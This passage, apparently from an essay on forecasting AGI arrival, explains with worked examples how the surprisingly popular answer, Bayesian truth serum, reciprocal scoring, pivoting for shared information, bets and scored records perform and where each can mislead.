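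Groupthink could still have shaped those assumptions. Baron's version of the theory requires only that people identify with a group, and eight weeks of discussion would not change whom they identify with. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would most likely treat such a change as a sign of new information, but could not rule out simple deference. The organisers had also chosen participants for their strong disagreement, and found the concerned group through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community.

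Researchers in other fields also tend to keep their theories after working with opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The lack of convergence about AI is therefore weak evidence that either side was unusually closed-minded.

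### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that lets a well-informed minority outvote the majority. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The organiser then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of a group say that a technology will arrive before 2040, but on average its members expect 75% to say so. "After 2040" gets 40% of the answers, more than the 25% they expected, so the rule picks it.

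To see why this can work, suppose 90% of people see evidence for an early date if the technology will arrive before 2040, and 60% do if it won't. Everyone knows these percentages and starts with odds of 4 to 3 in favour of an early date.

- People who see evidence for an early date raise its chance to two-thirds. They expect ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 60% = 80% of the group to say "before 2040".
- People who see evidence for a late date lower the chance of an early one to a quarter. They expect ¼ × 90% + ¾ × 60% = 67.5% to say "before 2040".
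- If the technology will in fact arrive late, 60% of people make the higher prediction and 40% make the lower one. The average is 75%.

The actual share of 60% is the share expected if the technology will arrive late. If it were going to arrive early, 90% of the group would say so and the average prediction would be about 79%, so the rule would pick "before 2040".

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Most respondents wrongly thought that Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who answered correctly expected to be in the minority, and the rule picked their answer.

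The gains were smaller for future events. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the rule with majority votes and with statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight. The table shows the share of correct predictions when the participants were knowledgeable.

| Events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular answer | FiveThirtyEight |
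|---|---|---|---|
| American football games | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 2018 American elections | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

Rutchick and colleagues called their findings inconclusive. With a general sample of students, the rule predicted football games less accurately than a majority vote.

For AGI, people's predictions about each other may reflect publicity more than evidence. If journalists mostly quote people with early dates, respondents may expect 75% to say "before 2040" whatever the truth is, and the rule will favour a late date for no good reason. Researchers who hide their forecasts could cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, 42% expected AGI before 2035 but their colleagues guessed that only 15% did, so the rule would pick "before 2035" only because the researchers had misread each other.

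Prelec had earlier designed a payment scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards honesty using a similar comparison. An answer's score is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In the example, "after 2040" scores ln(40/25) = 0.47 and "before 2040" scores ln(60/75) = −0.22. Respondents don't know these figures when they answer, but in theory they do best by being honest, because people who hold a view tend to expect more support for it than everyone else does. A member of the minority then has no financial reason to side with the majority, but someone who fears for their job would still need anonymity.

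### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers can't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecast for that year. With reciprocal scoring, they instead divide forecasters with good records into two teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to try to be accurate, they should try to be accurate too.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by lottery. The first two groups had almost the same median accuracy, and both did better than the control group. When the researchers scored people's full ranges of uncertainty, rewarding accuracy directly worked slightly better.

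The superforecasters on the panel had strong records on similar questions, and the researchers paid them for accuracy on outcomes that would be known within weeks. Forecasts of AGI would lack these advantages.

The COVID-19 tournament came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams who could not communicate estimated how many deaths various policies would prevent. Their policy rankings had a correlation of 0.83. But separate teams can agree closely and still make the same mistake. The forecasters' combined median for American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September.

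The payments can also reward conformity. Suppose a forecaster's own best date is *t*, and they expect the other team's median to be *m*. If they care about the truth with weight *a* and about the prize with weight *b*, they choose the date *f* that minimises *a*(*f* − *t*)² + *b*(*f* − *m*)². The solution is

*f* = (*at* + *bm*) / (*a* + *b*)

Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the other team will say 2033 will report 2033 if they care only about the prize, or 2039 if they give equal weight to winning it and reporting their own belief. After the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

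Karger and colleagues expect less of this when forecasters respect the other team's record. They also recommend large teams, so that forecasters need not ignore unusual evidence. If each member of a team of 50 has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. Large teams do not help with an AI company's confidential results. An employee would have to leave those results out of a forecast to match a team of outsiders. A prediction of other people's answers is also different from a probability of the event, as with the expert panel's question about its own members' votes.

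### Adjusting for shared information

Honest forecasters who never discuss their answers may still have read the same reports, and averaging their estimates gives that shared information too much weight. Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, propose a correction called pivoting. Each respondent gives an estimate and guesses the average of the others' estimates. If *F* is the average estimate and *G* is the average guess, the simplest version, the minimal pivot, gives a corrected estimate of *F* + (*F* − *G*).

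Suppose everyone in a large group has read a report that implies a wait of 20 years. Each person also has private evidence, which on average correctly points to 40 years. They give the two equal weight, so their average estimate is 30 years.

Forecasters can't see one another's private evidence, so each one's best guess is that it points, on average, to their own estimate. Someone whose estimate is 30 years therefore expects the others' estimates to average 25, halfway between 30 and the report's 20. The average guess across the group is also 25. The gap between 30 and 25 shows that the private evidence points to a longer wait than the report does, and the minimal pivot moves the answer to 35 years.

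In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) doubles the correction, which gives exactly 40 years here. Doubling would have overcorrected if people had relied more on their private evidence. Rilling proves that, under the model's assumptions, doubling is the largest correction of this kind that should never make a large group less accurate than its simple average.

Both corrections beat the simple average in all twelve sets of experimental data. When people estimated the calories in pictures of food, for example, the typical error fell from 419 calories to 399 with the minimal pivot and 382 with the doubled one. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped less with probabilities near 0% or 100%, which limits its use for very unlikely events.

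Publicity can distort this method's results too. If people's own estimates average 30 years but news coverage makes them expect an average of 10, doubling the 20-year correction gives a forecast of 70 years. Pivoting also assumes that private evidence is right on average. If people joined a field because their private evidence pointed to an early date, pivoting would move the group's forecast in the direction of the selection bias.

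### Bets and scored records

A bet gives people a reason to think again before repeating a fashionable date for AGI. Suppose one person gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and another gives it 10%. The first bets $300 that AGI will arrive by then, and the second bets $700 that it won't. By their own estimates, each can expect to gain $200.

Bets work less well for distant events. If money can earn 5% a year after inflation, a prize of $1,000 in 35 years is worth only $181 today. A world-changing event can also make the prize worthless, since nobody can collect after human extinction and a winner may have little use for the money if everyone has become enormously wealthy.

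In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to solve the first of these problems by paying the pessimist in advance. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030. But doubling in 13 years amounts to about 5.5% annual interest after inflation. Anyone willing to borrow at that rate could take Yudkowsky's side without expecting a catastrophe, so the bet is weak evidence of how likely he thought one was.

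Public scored records do not require an opponent, and anyone who copies a forecast that turns out to be wrong gets a worse score. But contests can encourage exaggeration if they reward only the winner. If twenty people all think an event has a 60% chance, someone who reports 100% has a 60% chance of beating the nineteen who report 60% on that question.

Track records also take a long time to build. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, telling skilled forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions, and the project that identified the first superforecasters needed nine months to collect enough answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because the results come too slowly and nobody knows which nearer events would be good substitutes. In the 2022 tournament on such threats,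 forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of the risk by 2100.
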